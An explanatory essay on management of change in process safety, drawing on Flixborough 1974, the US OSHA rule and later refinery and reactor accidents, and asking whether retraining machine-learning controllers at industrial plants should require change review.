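# Management of change from process safety, applied to retraining and updating AI models

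## What management of change is, and what happens when a model is retrained

Management of change (MOC) is the procedure by which a chemical plant reviews, authorises and records a modification before making it. It took shape after an explosion at Flixborough, England, in 1974. It covers changes to operating procedures, staffing and control limits as well as to pipes and pumps. *Introduction to Management of Change*, an overview from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes its purpose as ensuring that a change neither introduces a new hazard nor raises an existing risk without anyone knowing.

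Some industrial equipment now runs under controllers whose behaviour depends on parameters fitted to data. Software retrains these controllers by refitting the parameters every few weeks, or every night, which slightly changes how the equipment behaves. A technician who replaced a length of pipe with one of a different diameter would need a change request, a review and a signature, but retraining usually produces no change request. Should retraining require one, and how much of a procedure built for pipes and valves could keep up with a component that changes every week?

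### From request to closed record

Suppose a furnace heats oil as it flows through metal tubes past gas burners. A controller moves the fuel valve to keep the oil leaving the furnace at a set temperature. An engineer wants a larger fuel valve so that the furnace can heat more oil per hour.

Anyone may propose such a change under the flowchart in *Management of Change* (2011), a training course from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The plant first decides whether the new item is a replacement in kind, which is exempt from MOC. The US regulation, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, defines this as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". The engineer could replace a worn-out valve with an identical one without MOC, but a larger valve does not qualify. Sandia adds that an alternative part can qualify if the specification provides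 for it and it does not harm function or safety. Where no written specification exists, as with many procedures and jobs, the reviewer has to judge the new item against what the existing one was designed to do.

People get this decision wrong. The process safety consultant Olsen (2022), in *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications*, describes a plant that treated new pressure transmitters as replacements in kind because they had the same operating range as the old ones. Nobody had checked the pressure rating of their bodies, which was different, and the new transmitters leaked.

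If the item is not a replacement in kind, the proposer fills in a request that describes the change, its type, its technical basis and any time limit. The next step is a hazard review, a structured examination of what could go wrong because of the change, and how badly. One widely used method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a small team goes through the plant section by section and pairs guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For each pairing that could really happen, the team works out the causes, the consequences and whether the existing safeguards are enough. For the furnace, the team might identify a fuel valve stuck open as a cause of "more temperature". The larger valve admits more gas than the old one, so the tubes would overheat sooner and the automatic fuel shut-off may now have to act earlier, which the engineer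 who wanted more output had no particular reason to consider.

Practitioners disagree about how far a plant may scale down the review. AIChE accepts that a company with lower risks may rely on trained employees to manage changes informally. Olsen (2021), in *Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment for Smaller Changes*, wants the same method used for every process change, however small, and estimates that reviewing a single component may take less than an hour or two. Olsen also warns against screening forms that ask whether a change could introduce hazards, because the review is meant to determine that, and says the forms should ask what kind of change it is instead.

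Qualified people who are normally independent of the proposer review the request, and the plant then authorises, amends or rejects it. Someone outside the review team often gives the final approval. Staff fit the valve, update the drawings, safe limits and procedures, and inform or train the affected operators and maintenance workers. Before the furnace restarts, a pre-startup safety review checks that the change matches the approved design and that the training is complete. Sandia notes that a change with no physical part, such as a new procedure, may not need this last check. The plant closes the record once it has finished the follow-up tasks and, if the change was temporary, restored the old arrangement.

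Olsen says one purpose of MOC is to slow the work down, because the necessary reviews would not otherwise happen. Sandia's trainers insist that plants manage proposed improvements like any other change. The same rule would cover every retrained model, since each one is a proposed improvement.

### One retraining cycle

A conventional controller on the furnace follows a written rule. The most common type, the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, adds up the present temperature error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a weight that an engineer has set. Anyone with the training can work out from the three weights how the valve will move. A learned controller has no such rule. It converts readings of temperature and flow into a valve position through parameters, often many thousands of them, that software has fitted to plant records or found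 by trial in a simulation. An engineer can learn almost nothing about how the valve's movements will differ by comparing the old and new parameters, so somebody has to run both versions to find out.

The parameters fit the plant as it was when the data was collected, but the plant changes. In the furnace, carbon builds up inside the tubes and the composition of the gas supply varies. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) lists similar changes in the polymer processes of car-parts factories: raw material differs from lot to lot, dies and heaters wear slowly and then change abruptly at maintenance, and the factory's temperature and humidity follow the seasons. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy "drift". Because a controller can get worse even when nobody has touched it, leaving a model alone is not automatically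 the safe choice.

Gu and colleagues work for Liveline Technologies, whose system has run in automotive plants since 2023 and manages over 200 pairs of models on ten production lines. In each pair, one model predicts how the process will respond and the other controls it. Their account is among the more detailed descriptions of a retraining pipeline, the software that gathers new data, trains a new version of the model, tests it and puts it into service with little or no human action.

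Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a reference guide to automated machine learning, lists the common triggers for a retraining cycle: a manual request, a schedule, the arrival of new data, a fall in performance, or a marked shift in the data. At Liveline, a program checks every plant weekly, and each product averages 3.2 cycles a quarter. Falling performance triggers 32% of the cycles, and equipment or process changes, such as new tooling, trigger the other 68%. So at a plant with MOC, a fully reviewed equipment or process change could trigger an unreviewed change to the controller.

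Next the pipeline extracts recent sensor records and discards unsuitable ones; Liveline's data check rejects 8 to 12% of packages. Liveline's software then trains several candidate prediction models, keeps the best, and uses it to train several candidate controllers by trial and error. The candidates use different families of neural network and different learning algorithms, and the type selected may change from one cycle to the next. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement for the chilled-water valves that cool a hotel. At 02:00 each night, a small computer in the building refits the controller on that day's records and older ones, without simulation.

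The new version must then pass an automatic test, called the promotion gate, before it replaces the version in service. To pass Liveline's gate, it must beat the current version on aggregate measures and also clear fixed thresholds. Of the retrained models, 78% pass. Half the weight in the controller's score is a penalty for settings that depart from what human operators have been choosing. Gu and colleagues added this penalty to build trust. When they switched it off at one plant for six months, operators overrode 23% of the new controllers, in a sample of only 15, even though these had met every accuracy threshold.

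That penalty is the closest thing in the gate to a measure of changed behaviour, but it is crude. Under the paper's formula, the software averages the differences between suggested and observed settings before taking the absolute value, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. A furnace controller that fired too hard at low oil flow and too gently at high flow could score as a close match to past practice. Google Cloud's advice partly addresses this problem by recommending checks that performance holds up on separate segments of the data as well as overall, though someone still has to choose the segments.

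A gate is a partial form of revalidation, which means testing after a change whether a system still meets the requirements it was accepted on. How much of revalidation a gate covers depends on those requirements. *Concept for a Technical Infrastructure for Management of Predictive Models* (2021) calls for validating each re-tuned industrial model to ensure the functional safety of the plant, which requires much more than comparing average errors.

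Deployment can be very quick. In the hotel system, the software replaces one file between two control decisions, and copying the old file back reverses the change. Limits with no learned part prevent any version of the controller from moving a valve by more than ten percentage points in a five-minute cycle. So far the controller has run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs its advice without acting on it. Liveline's controllers do act on the process, with a PID controller running in parallel, ready to take over. After deployment, Liveline's software compares incoming sensor data with the data used to build the current model, and a large enough difference starts the next retraining cycle.

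Gu and colleagues describe the whole loop as running "without human intervention". None of its seven stages is a change request, a hazard review or an authorisation by a named person. Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents attributed to the learned controllers, based on the company's own dashboards. People make their decisions earlier, when they set the limits and the scoring weights. Google Cloud makes the same point about automated retraining in general, where a team deploys a whole training pipeline that then delivers new models by itself. People approve the pipeline, and that approval also covers the models it later produces.

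With a pushed update, the supplier trains the new version, typically for many customers at once, and installs it on controllers already in use without each operator deciding to take it. The plant may never see the training data or the test results, and may have no way to restore the old version. A bad pushed update can reach every furnace with that controller on the same day, whereas a bad local run affects only one. Nobody at the plant proposes the change, so MOC has no proposal to start from. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA advises operators to ask suppliers whether the product can work without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and to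 keep the ability to disable AI features themselves.

### Whether a new version counts as a change

Sandia's course defines a change as any addition, process modification or substitute item that is not a replacement in kind. A new model version is a substitute item, so whether it counts as a change depends on whether it meets the existing specification. A learned controller may have no specification beyond a target score, in which case every version that reaches the score is a replacement in kind and MOC never applies. But if the specification also covers how the furnace should respond at low flow, during start-up or with a failed sensor, reaching the score is very little evidence that the new version is a replacement in kind.

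A second exemption supports the same conclusion as the first. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) excludes from its definition of change any adjustment to a control system within pre-defined parameters, such as a temperature that may fluctuate within a certain range. An operator who raises the furnace setpoint by five degrees inside the approved range has therefore not made a change. The case for exempting a retrained controller whose commands stay inside the old limits is weaker, because retraining replaces the rule that moves the value within the range. A hazard review may have relied on that rule, for instance on how slowly the fuel valve opens when the oil flow drops.

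Official advice does not settle whether retraining a model should go through management of change. CISA tells operators to keep refining models with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. It suggests using a plant's existing change management process for the recommendations that an AI system makes, but does not include that step in its advice on updating the model.

### A version log and a change record

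Retraining pipelines keep records, often better ones than a busy maintenance department keeps. For each run, the pipeline in Google Cloud's guide stores the software versions, the start and end times, who or what executed the run, the settings, the location of the data and other outputs, the evaluation scores and a pointer to the previous model. An engineer can use these records to reproduce a version or go back to an earlier one. The guide's list leaves out how the new version behaves differently and why anyone judged the difference acceptable. The table uses invented details to show what each kind of record might contain after one night's retraining of the furnace controller.

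| | Version log | Change record |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Version 41 replaced version 40 at 02:00 on Sunday | At low oil flow, version 41 opens the fuel valve faster than version 40 |
| Evidence | Average temperature error fell from 2.1 to 1.8 °C | Both versions run on the same low-flow cases, with estimated tube temperatures |
| Reason for acceptance | Score beat the version in service | The low-flow shut-off still cuts the fuel before the tubes reach their limit |
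| Who accepted it | Scheduled job | A named engineer outside the team that trained the model |
| Who knows about it | No entry | Operators on every shift |

Both columns describe the same night, and both can be accurate. If an operator finds the tubes running hot on Monday, the log shows that a new version went in, while the change record gives the operator a reason to check the fuel valve.

Plants also keep logs. Sandia recommends listing all changes by MOC number in a spreadsheet, chiefly to track their status and catch temporary changes that have exceeded their time limit. Each MOC number refers to a request that somebody has to review and authorise, unlike a model's version number, which identifies a file of parameters and its scores.

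A pipeline can be built to require more. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of controls on machine learning in service. Some of the designs in those studies automatically block an update that misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable origin. But the review found that most such tools detect, document or govern one part of a model's life, and seldom connect the technical evidence to a person who answers for the decision. Many of the studies offered designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic service.

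## Flixborough, 1974

The works at Flixborough belonged to Nypro (UK), a joint company of Dutch State Mines and Britain's National Coal Board, and made a raw material for nylon. In one stage, air reacted with hot cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol. Gravity carried the cyclohexane through a row of six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the one before. It was at 155 °C, far above its normal boiling point, and only a pressure of about 8.6 bar kept it liquid, so any large leak would turn to vapour almost at once. Short pipes 28 inches across joined the reactors, and each pipe contained a bellows, a flexible corrugated section that lets the hot metal expand.

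A Court of Inquiry heard 173 witnesses and set out what happened next in the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

### A bypass in four days

On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from reactor 5. The next morning the plant manager saw a crack about six feet long in the reactor's outer steel shell. Staff had earlier improvised by spraying cooling water on the reactor to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the treated water had corroded the steel and caused the crack. *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* (Mundy, 2024) includes the spraying in its account, so one unreviewed change had created the need for another.

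Managers and engineers met that morning and decided to take out reactor 5, connect reactor 4 to reactor 6 with a temporary pipe, and restart on five reactors as soon as possible. Only the area engineer, Blackman, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why reactor 5 had cracked or whether the other five were cracking too. Everyone saw the connecting pipe as a routine plumbing job, and nobody noticed that its ends would be at different heights. The Court accepted that none of them knowingly took a risk with safety, but it had no doubt that the wish to resume production led them to overlook the hazards.

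The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year and Nypro had not yet replaced him. The man coordinating the department had an electrical qualification, and in the Court's view the company should not have given him the job even temporarily. The two most senior managers were chemical engineers. Nypro knew about the gap and had told its staff that they could call on a senior engineer at a Coal Board subsidiary. That engineer later told the Court that he would have insisted on finding the cause of the crack and inspecting the other reactors first. Trevor Kletz, then a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, writes in *The Management of Organisational Change* (2003) that nobody called him because the men who designed and built the pipe did not realise that the task was beyond their competence. Offering expert advice on request does little to help people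 who don't realise they need it, and a change procedure that begins with a request has the same weakness.

The largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches across. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow and that, as a straight pipe, it would withstand the working pressure. But because of the difference in height, the pipe they needed had two bends. The workshop welded three lengths into a dog-leg, and fitters bolted it at each end to the old 28-inch stubs with their bellows. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody looked at the British Standard for such pipework or the bellows manufacturer's design guide. The assembly rested on scaffold poles meant to support it during fitting, with nothing to hold it down or stop it moving sideways. Blackman had sketched a proper support fixed to the reactor plinth, but nobody built it and he did not insist. The pipe itself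 was accurately made and soundly welded.

Staff then filled the system with nitrogen to check for leaks. They found one, re-welded the pipe, and raised the pressure to about 8.8 bar, barely above normal working pressure. The plant's safety valves did not open until 10.8 bar, so the pressure could rise well above any the pipe had previously held. The British Standard called for a test at 1.3 times the design pressure, about 11.2 bar, preferably with water. The Court thought that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster. The staff's test could show whether the joints leaked, but very little about how strong the pipe was. Similarly, a promotion gate that scores a new controller on recent, mostly ordinary plant records probably shows little about how it would handle unusual conditions.

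By 4 am on 1 April the plant was running again, and for two months the bypass worked without trouble. One witness saw the pipe lift slightly off its poles under pressure, but no one took this as a warning. At the end of May the plant was shut down to repair a leak elsewhere.

During the restart on Saturday 1 June, pressure rose unusually fast in the early hours, and nitrogen was running short, which discouraged operators from venting gas to bring the pressure down. The pressure reached about 9.0 bar during the morning, while the reactors were still below their working temperature. The Court thought it likely that the afternoon shift reached a similar pressure with the reactors fully hot. This was only slightly outside normal conditions, and careful operators could be expected to allow it. But the bypass had never been under that pressure and temperature together, so its two months of good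 service did not show that it could withstand them.

At about 4.53 pm a cloud of escaped cyclohexane exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and destroyed the instrument records of the last shift. Many more people would have been on the site on an ordinary working day.

### The missing calculation

Nobody at Nypro worked out how hard the pressure would push on the bypass. The sum needs only the pressure and the width of the bellows. A pressure of 8.6 bar is 860,000 newtons per square metre, and a circle 28 inches (0.71 metres) across has an area of about 0.40 square metres:

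force = pressure × area ≈ 860,000 × 0.40 ≈ 340,000 newtons

That is the weight of about 35 tonnes, pushing inwards at each end of the pipe. The Department of Employment report gives a higher figure, 38 tonnes, because pressure also acts inside the folds of a bellows, which are wider than the bore. At this pressure, a thrust of 38 tonnes would act on a circle about 0.74 metres across.

The original design could cope with this force because each bellows was between two heavy, fixed vessels. A light pipe on scaffold poles was another matter. If the pipe had been straight, the two thrusts would at least have met head-on and cancelled out. In the dog-leg, one pushed along a higher line than the other, so together they tried to turn the pipe. The turning moment is the thrust multiplied by the vertical offset between the two lines. The bellows had to resist it with sideways forces, whose size is

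sideways force = thrust × (vertical offset ÷ distance between the bellows)

The Court put this force at about 2.8 tonnes, which implies an offset of only about 7% of the distance between the bellows. But bellows are built to stretch and compress along their length, and should carry no sideways force in normal service. The one strength check staff made treated the pipe as straight, which makes the offset zero, so it could not have revealed the problem.

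An hour's review by a competent mechanical engineer would probably have stopped the restart. The engineer could have measured the heights of the two openings, done the sum above, and opened the manufacturer's guide, which shows with diagrams that a pipe between two bellows that are out of line needs proper support. Looking up the test pressure would have taken a few more minutes. The reviewer needed only to see that nobody had shown the pipe to be strong enough, and did not have to predict the pressure at which it would fail. The Court found that engineers in 1974 did not know enough to estimate that pressure reliably, and it had to commission months of experiments.

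The Court, a little more cautious, believed that a few extra days would have revealed at least some of the problems, but it could not be certain. Much depends on who reviews the change, since the people at the meeting on 28 March might well have spent the hour confirming each other's assumptions.

ICI had faced a similar job two years earlier. According to ICI's *Safety Newsletter No. 72* (1975), a large vessel for separating catalyst dust developed a small hole, and the company replaced it with a temporary pipe 36 inches across, with two bends. Engineers first examined everything else that might have eroded. The engineering department then worked until 10 pm one evening to design the pipe and its supports. The plant was back in full production nine days after the leak, several days longer than Nypro took, though the design work accounted for very little of that. ICI wrote this account of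 its own good work after Flixborough, but it also described a case that went less well. Kletz (1976), in *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?*, describes how a plant engineer at ICI replaced a heat exchanger with an unsupported length of pipe, which put a sideways thrust on nearby bellows. The engineer had not consulted the piping experts because this pipe, unlike the one at Flixborough, was straight. A few days before start-up, a senior engineer happened to look round the plant and questioned the design, and the company added a support.

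### What failed first

Everyone at the inquiry agreed that the bypass had broken and released the cyclohexane that caused the main explosion, but they disagreed about why it had broken.

The Court concluded that the pressure inside the pipe was enough to rupture it, an explanation that became known as the 20-inch hypothesis. Experiments supported it only indirectly. Investigators built a replica of the bypass at Flixborough and raised the pressure. At about 9.6 bar the bellows suddenly bulged out of shape, which engineers call squirming, but they did not leak. They burst only at 14.3 bar, well above the safety-valve setting. To explain a rupture at lower pressure, Professor Newland of the University of Sheffield proposed that a sudden squirm would set the pipe swinging, and that its momentum could then fold it at a bend and tear the bellows off. His calculations gave this a low probability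 at the pressure the Court thought likely on the last shift. The Court accepted the explanation but admitted that a more probable one would readily displace it.

Nypro's advisers offered another explanation. Investigators had found a 50-inch split in a nearby 8-inch pipe. On the 8-inch hypothesis, that pipe failed first, the escaping vapour caused a small explosion, and the blast brought down the bypass. The Court objected that this required a long chain of separate events, most of them improbable, and compared it to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. Cox, the hypothesis's main advocate, argued in *Flixborough* (1975) that the Court's commitment to the 20-inch hypothesis had led it to present the evidence in a way that made contrary evidence hard to assess. HSE, the British safety regulator, allows in *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* that a fire on the 8-inch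 pipe may have caused the rupture.

Other engineers have suggested that flowing liquid made the unsupported bypass vibrate until a bellows cracked from fatigue. A small leak could then have exploded and brought down the rest. The Court had dismissed the idea of a small initial tear because its tests produced one only at very high pressure, but those tests did not reproduce weeks of vibration, which can crack metal at loads it would easily survive once. A fourth explanation is that water collected at the bottom of Reactor 4, which had run without a working stirrer since November 1973, and then boiled violently as the reactor heated up, sending a surge into the bypass. If that is right, running without the stirrer was another change that deserved a review.

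The dispute makes little difference to the case for management of change. In all four accounts the bypass breaks, and no qualified person had checked whether it was strong enough. The 8-inch hypothesis is the closest to an exception, since an outside explosion might have damaged a well-designed pipe too. But the Court found that the bypass was already close to squirming at working pressure, so a small push could have been enough. Robert Skelton of the University of Cambridge, discussing the rival theories with Chemistry World, was sure at least that Nypro had done "no proper safety studies".

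### Whether it could happen again

The Court concluded that the plant was well designed and well built, that the disaster was due entirely to a coincidence of unlikely errors in one modification, and that such a combination was very unlikely to recur.

Critics in the industry rejected both parts of this. They pointed out that a single failure could destroy the plant without giving anyone time to act, which is hard to reconcile with good design. The Court itself had found that nobody involved in designing or building the plant had imagined a major disaster happening instantly. Kletz went further and asked why a process needed to hold so much hot, flammable liquid.

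They also denied that the errors were a coincidence. If a plant made each of five mistakes on one modification in ten (an invented figure), and the mistakes were independent, all five would occur together once in 100,000 modifications. But if all five happened whenever nobody reviewed the work, they would occur together as often as the plant skipped the review. The missing drawing, the unread guide, the absent supports and the inadequate test at Flixborough look much more like the second case. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, and the Court's own report supports them, saying that a better system of "feedback and controls" could well have prevented the serious errors in the bypass.

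The Court's main recommendation was that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant. The rule is sound, but somebody first has to recognise that a modification is taking place.

### ICI's answer

In February 1975, before the Court had reported, a group of managers and engineers in ICI's petrochemicals division began meeting nearly every week to discuss accidents that modifications had caused at ICI and elsewhere. Kletz published their conclusions in January 1976.

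Large projects were fairly well controlled because someone had to approve the money. The proposer had to write a justification, and technical staff usually considered it carefully. Small modifications cost too little to need approval, and often the only paperwork was a note to the workshop or a permit for the job. On one heated storage tank, somebody had blanked off a six-inch vent and used a three-inch opening instead. The smaller vent became blocked, and compressed air at 75 pounds per square inch entered a tank designed for five. The end of the tank blew off and killed two men. Cost would also be a poor guide to the danger of retraining a model, since one more automated run costs very little.

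The division therefore required a competent manager and engineer to authorise every modification, "however cheap" or temporary, in writing before anyone made it. A specialist also had to approve changes to instruments or electrical equipment. The reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether the change affected the relief valves, alarms or automatic shutdowns, and whether it would take equipment beyond its design conditions. US law adopted the same principle of written control in 1992.

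The depth of the review depended on the size of the change. A major modification got an operability study (HAZOP), a method ICI had developed. (The first course for outsiders, held shortly after Flixborough, was full, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016).) Kletz thought it impractical to assemble a team for every small change, so minor ones got a two-part form. In the top part, the assessors underlined everything the proposal would alter, from temperature to pipe supports. The bottom part had 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the change could create a new cause of excess pressure. Kletz wanted two or three people to fill in the form together, with a diagram in front of them, and warned that without the top part, answering the questions could become "a perfunctory series of ticks".

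The group found that after several accidents nobody could discover who had made the modification or when, and all four shifts denied making it. More worryingly, reviewing changes one at a time may not be enough. On one plant, the start-up team knew that modifications could be dangerous and tried to check each one as they made it. A year later, a review of the whole pressure-relief system found twelve places where the original safety assumptions no longer held.

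Kletz acknowledged that the procedure took considerable time, and suggested that a company could make fewer modifications with the same staff. In his experience, the procedure reduced the number of modifications anyway, and the remaining ones were better. A plant's operators have less freedom to follow this advice if its controller loses accuracy without updates.

At first, the procedure covered equipment and process conditions but not staffing, although Nypro's vacant engineering post had been as important a change as the pipe. Kletz observed in 2003 that companies had taken decades to start reviewing organisational changes in the same way.

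Even within the procedure's scope, ICI kept meeting changes that people did not recognise as changes. In one case at its Wilton site, a repair crew had no straight-through valve for a vent line and fitted a right-angled one. When someone opened the vent, the escaping gas whipped the pipe round. The ICI newsletter that reported the case said that many people might not have thought so slight a change worth putting through the procedure. ICI's *Old Plants and Modern Standards* (1981) describes a case at another company, where a chemical reaction ran out of control on the first batch after a four-week holiday, although nobody had modified anything. An acid used in the process had probably sat in its steel tank throughout the break and dissolved enough iron to speed up the reaction.

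## The 1992 US rule and the accidents that tested it

Since 1992, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has required plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to manage changes under a written procedure. The requirement is paragraph (l) of its standard on highly hazardous chemicals, 29 CFR 1910.119. It applies to processes that hold at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, or a threshold amount of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 100 pounds of phosgene. Exceptions include retail shops and drilling rigs. The rule would probably not cover a machine-learning controller in a hotel or a car-parts factory.

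### Paragraph (l), clause by clause

The first clause requires written procedures for managing changes to "process chemicals, technology, equipment, and procedures", and to facilities that affect a covered process. The list leaves out staffing, which mattered so much at Flixborough. The clause also exempts replacements in kind, and the paragraph doesn't require anyone to record why an item qualified. If a technician wrongly treats a new part as a replacement in kind, as happened with Olsen's leaking transmitters, the plant may have no record of the decision.

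The second clause requires the procedure to address five matters before any change. The table applies them to the larger fuel valve on the furnace, using invented details.

| Matter to address | Larger fuel valve |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Calculation of the fuel flow needed for the extra output |
| Impact on safety and health | A valve stuck open would overheat the tubes sooner |
| Modifications to operating procedures | New valve positions for lighting the burners |
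| Necessary time period | Permanent, from the June restart |
| Authorisation requirements | Signatures of the operations manager and the safety engineer |

The plant largely decides how thoroughly to address them. Paragraph (l) specifies no method, no team and no rank for the person who authorises a change. By contrast, for the full hazard analysis of a process, OSHA names six acceptable methods, including HAZOP, and requires a team in which someone knows the process and someone knows the method. An appendix to the standard, *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, accepts a checklist and one authorised reviewer for a change whose effect is minor and well understood. For a complex change, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

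The other three clauses cover training and documents. Before the affected part of the process starts up, the employer must inform and train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose work the change affects. The employer must also update the operating procedures and the process safety information, a file that whoever reviews the next change will work from. The file includes the safe limits for temperature, pressure and flow, the consequences of exceeding them, and the design of the relief valves and automatic shutdowns.

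OSHA's standard also requires a pre-startup safety review when a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. Reviewers check the design, the training and whether the procedures are adequate, and they confirm that the change met the management-of-change requirements in paragraph (l). Whether a change triggers this review depends on how much the process safety information covers. If it recorded only a controller's target temperature, a new version of the controller would not change it and so would not trigger a review.

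A team must also update and revalidate the hazard analysis of the whole process at least every five years, so that it matches the current plant. Revalidating here means going through the written analysis again, not testing the equipment.

### Whether software counts as equipment

In the appendix, OSHA lists "computer program revisions" as equipment changes, along with changes in alarms and interlocks. When OSHA wrote the standard, a program usually changed because somebody had edited it. Retraining normally changes only the numbers that the code uses, so a plant could argue that it has not revised any program. The argument seems weak, because either kind of change makes the equipment behave differently. But the appendix is not binding, so OSHA would have to show that a plant that ignored it had broken paragraph (l) itself.

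Other guidance also covers software. The JRC counts changes in supporting IT programmes and control-room configurations as technical changes. *Management of change*, by the insurance broker Marsh, lists changes to process control software, emergency shutdown logic and alarm settings. However, Marsh lets a site leave out control-system changes within defined parameters if another documented process covers them. A company could present its retraining pipeline as such a process.

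Another passage in OSHA's appendix is harder to satisfy with a learned controller. In that passage, operating instructions for computerised control systems "need to describe the logic of the software", because operators may not otherwise see how the software relates to the equipment. An engineer could describe the logic of a PID controller in a page, but not that of a controller with thousands of fitted parameters.

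OSHA is unlikely to update the wording soon. The US government issued its latest regulatory agenda on 3 July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). The law firm Orr & Reno lists the revision of the process safety standard among the agenda's long-term actions, which means OSHA expects to take no new action on it for at least twelve months. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, whose strictest tier is based on OSHA's standard, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to realign its rule with OSHA's and remove requirements it considers unnecessary.

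### A coke drum and a blocked reactor

*Management of Change* (2001), from the US Chemical Safety Board, describes two accidents in the autumn of 1998 that began when people devised an unusual way to deal with an unusual situation. The board investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate.

At the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a coking unit turned tar-like oil into lighter fuels. Operators filled a steel drum several storeys high with a hot tarry mass, which set into solid coke when they cooled it with steam and then water. On 24 November a storm cut the power when one drum was about 7% full. The power returned after two hours, but restoring steam production took another ten. By then tar had begun to set in the inlet pipe, and operators could not get steam into the drum by the normal route.

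In 1996, staff at the refinery had cooled another partly filled drum with water, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, oil and coke came out. An internal investigation recommended a written procedure for such drums, but nobody completed it. In 1998 the supervisor remembered the torrent, ruled out water and left the drum to cool overnight. The next morning he and the operators met without an engineer to decide how to empty it. The bottom flange felt cool. Sensors on the outside of the drum, under the insulation, read about 230 °F (110 °C), against 800 °F (430 °C) for a typical full drum. The group decided it was safe to open the drum if they first injected some steam. They did so, but probably little of the steam entered the drum.

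They took precautions against the hazards they had thought of, keeping most people away and giving breathing apparatus to the workers who undid the bolts. When they lowered the bottom cover, hot vapour escaped and caught fire. The fire killed the supervisor, an operator and four contractors.

Only the material next to the wall had cooled. In the core, the remaining heat was still breaking down the oil and producing hot vapour under pressure. The Board noted that heat-transfer calculations would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool. A rough version takes one line, because the time heat needs to escape from a solid grows with the square of the distance it has to travel:

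time ≈ distance² ÷ thermal diffusivity

Thermal diffusivity measures how fast a temperature change spreads through a material. For bitumen, a reasonable stand-in for the drum's contents, it is about 10⁻⁷ square metres per second (a textbook figure, not the Board's). The cooling would have reached about 12 centimetres in from the wall in the 37 hours between the power cut and the fire, and would have taken about four weeks to reach half a metre.

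Six weeks before the Equilon fire, a reactor exploded at CONDEA Vista's plant in Baltimore, which made a detergent ingredient. About three months before the explosion, the plant had stopped adding its catalyst, aluminium chloride, as a powder and begun making it inside the reactor from powdered aluminium and hydrogen chloride. The aluminium was denser than the aluminium chloride powder, and at first operators added too much of it. The stirrer could not mix it all, and a sludge settled and blocked the outlet at the bottom.

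A chemist tested fresh aluminium powder with water and saw no reaction. A sample of the sludge did react, giving off heat and a white gas, but the chemist still thought water was suitable for dissolving it. After an engineer did some calculations, the two recommended adding eight parts of water to one of solids, as fast as possible so that the water would absorb the heat. The gas could escape freely in the laboratory, but the reactor was far more enclosed and held much more sludge. After staff added the water, the temperature reading rose by 5 to 10 °C and levelled off, and the chemist and the engineer went home. The sensor was in a stagnant pipe between the reactor and another vessel, so it did not measure the temperature of the sludge.

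Two supervisors then agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. One of them left the night shift a one-line instruction to clear the blockage with steam. The night shift applied the steam continuously, and the reactor exploded within minutes. Nobody was close by, but four people were injured, and the damage came to about $13 million.

Nobody at either plant treated the new way of working as a change that needed authorisation. The Chemical Safety Board pointed out that neither situation was an emergency and that there had been time to investigate each one properly. Its main lesson was that MOC should cover abnormal situations and departures from normal operation as well as planned alterations. It advised plants to set limits for process conditions and train staff to recognise when a departure is significant enough to need a review.

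The lesson was not entirely new, since OSHA's appendix already called for MOC whenever a plant operates outside its established limits. But limits alone might not have helped at Equilon, because the refinery had no procedure for a partly filled drum and so probably had no limits for one either. The reading that misled everyone was also unusually low, which looked reassuring. Industry guidance from 1989, which the Board quotes, fits the case better. Under that guidance, anyone who wants to depart from normal practice must explain the departure, the reasons for it, its hazards and how long it will last, and get approval from a suitably senior manager.

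The CONDEA Vista accident is weaker support for MOC. Two qualified people examined the plan to use water and missed important hazards, so having someone look at a change is clearly not enough. The Board thought a formal hazard analysis could have helped find those hazards, which is plausible. The steam that set off the explosion got no technical review.

### Creeping change

Creeping change has no equivalent of the meeting at Equilon, where someone could have asked for a review. Goff and Holroyd (2017), in *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*, describe it as small changes that often go unnoticed and can add up to a significant change whose hazards no one has studied.

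One of their examples is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Fuel leaks across the fleet increased fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to about 40 a year, but nobody analysed the trend because people saw leaks on old aircraft as inevitable. In 2006 escaped fuel caught fire on a Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Another of their examples is BP's Texas City refinery, where maintenance workers had used temporary trailers close to a distillation column for 30 years without anyone questioning it. The trailers added to the death toll when an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Marsh gives less dramatic signs, such as raw material that stays at the edge of its acceptable range for long periods, or pipe vibration that used to be rare and is now routine.

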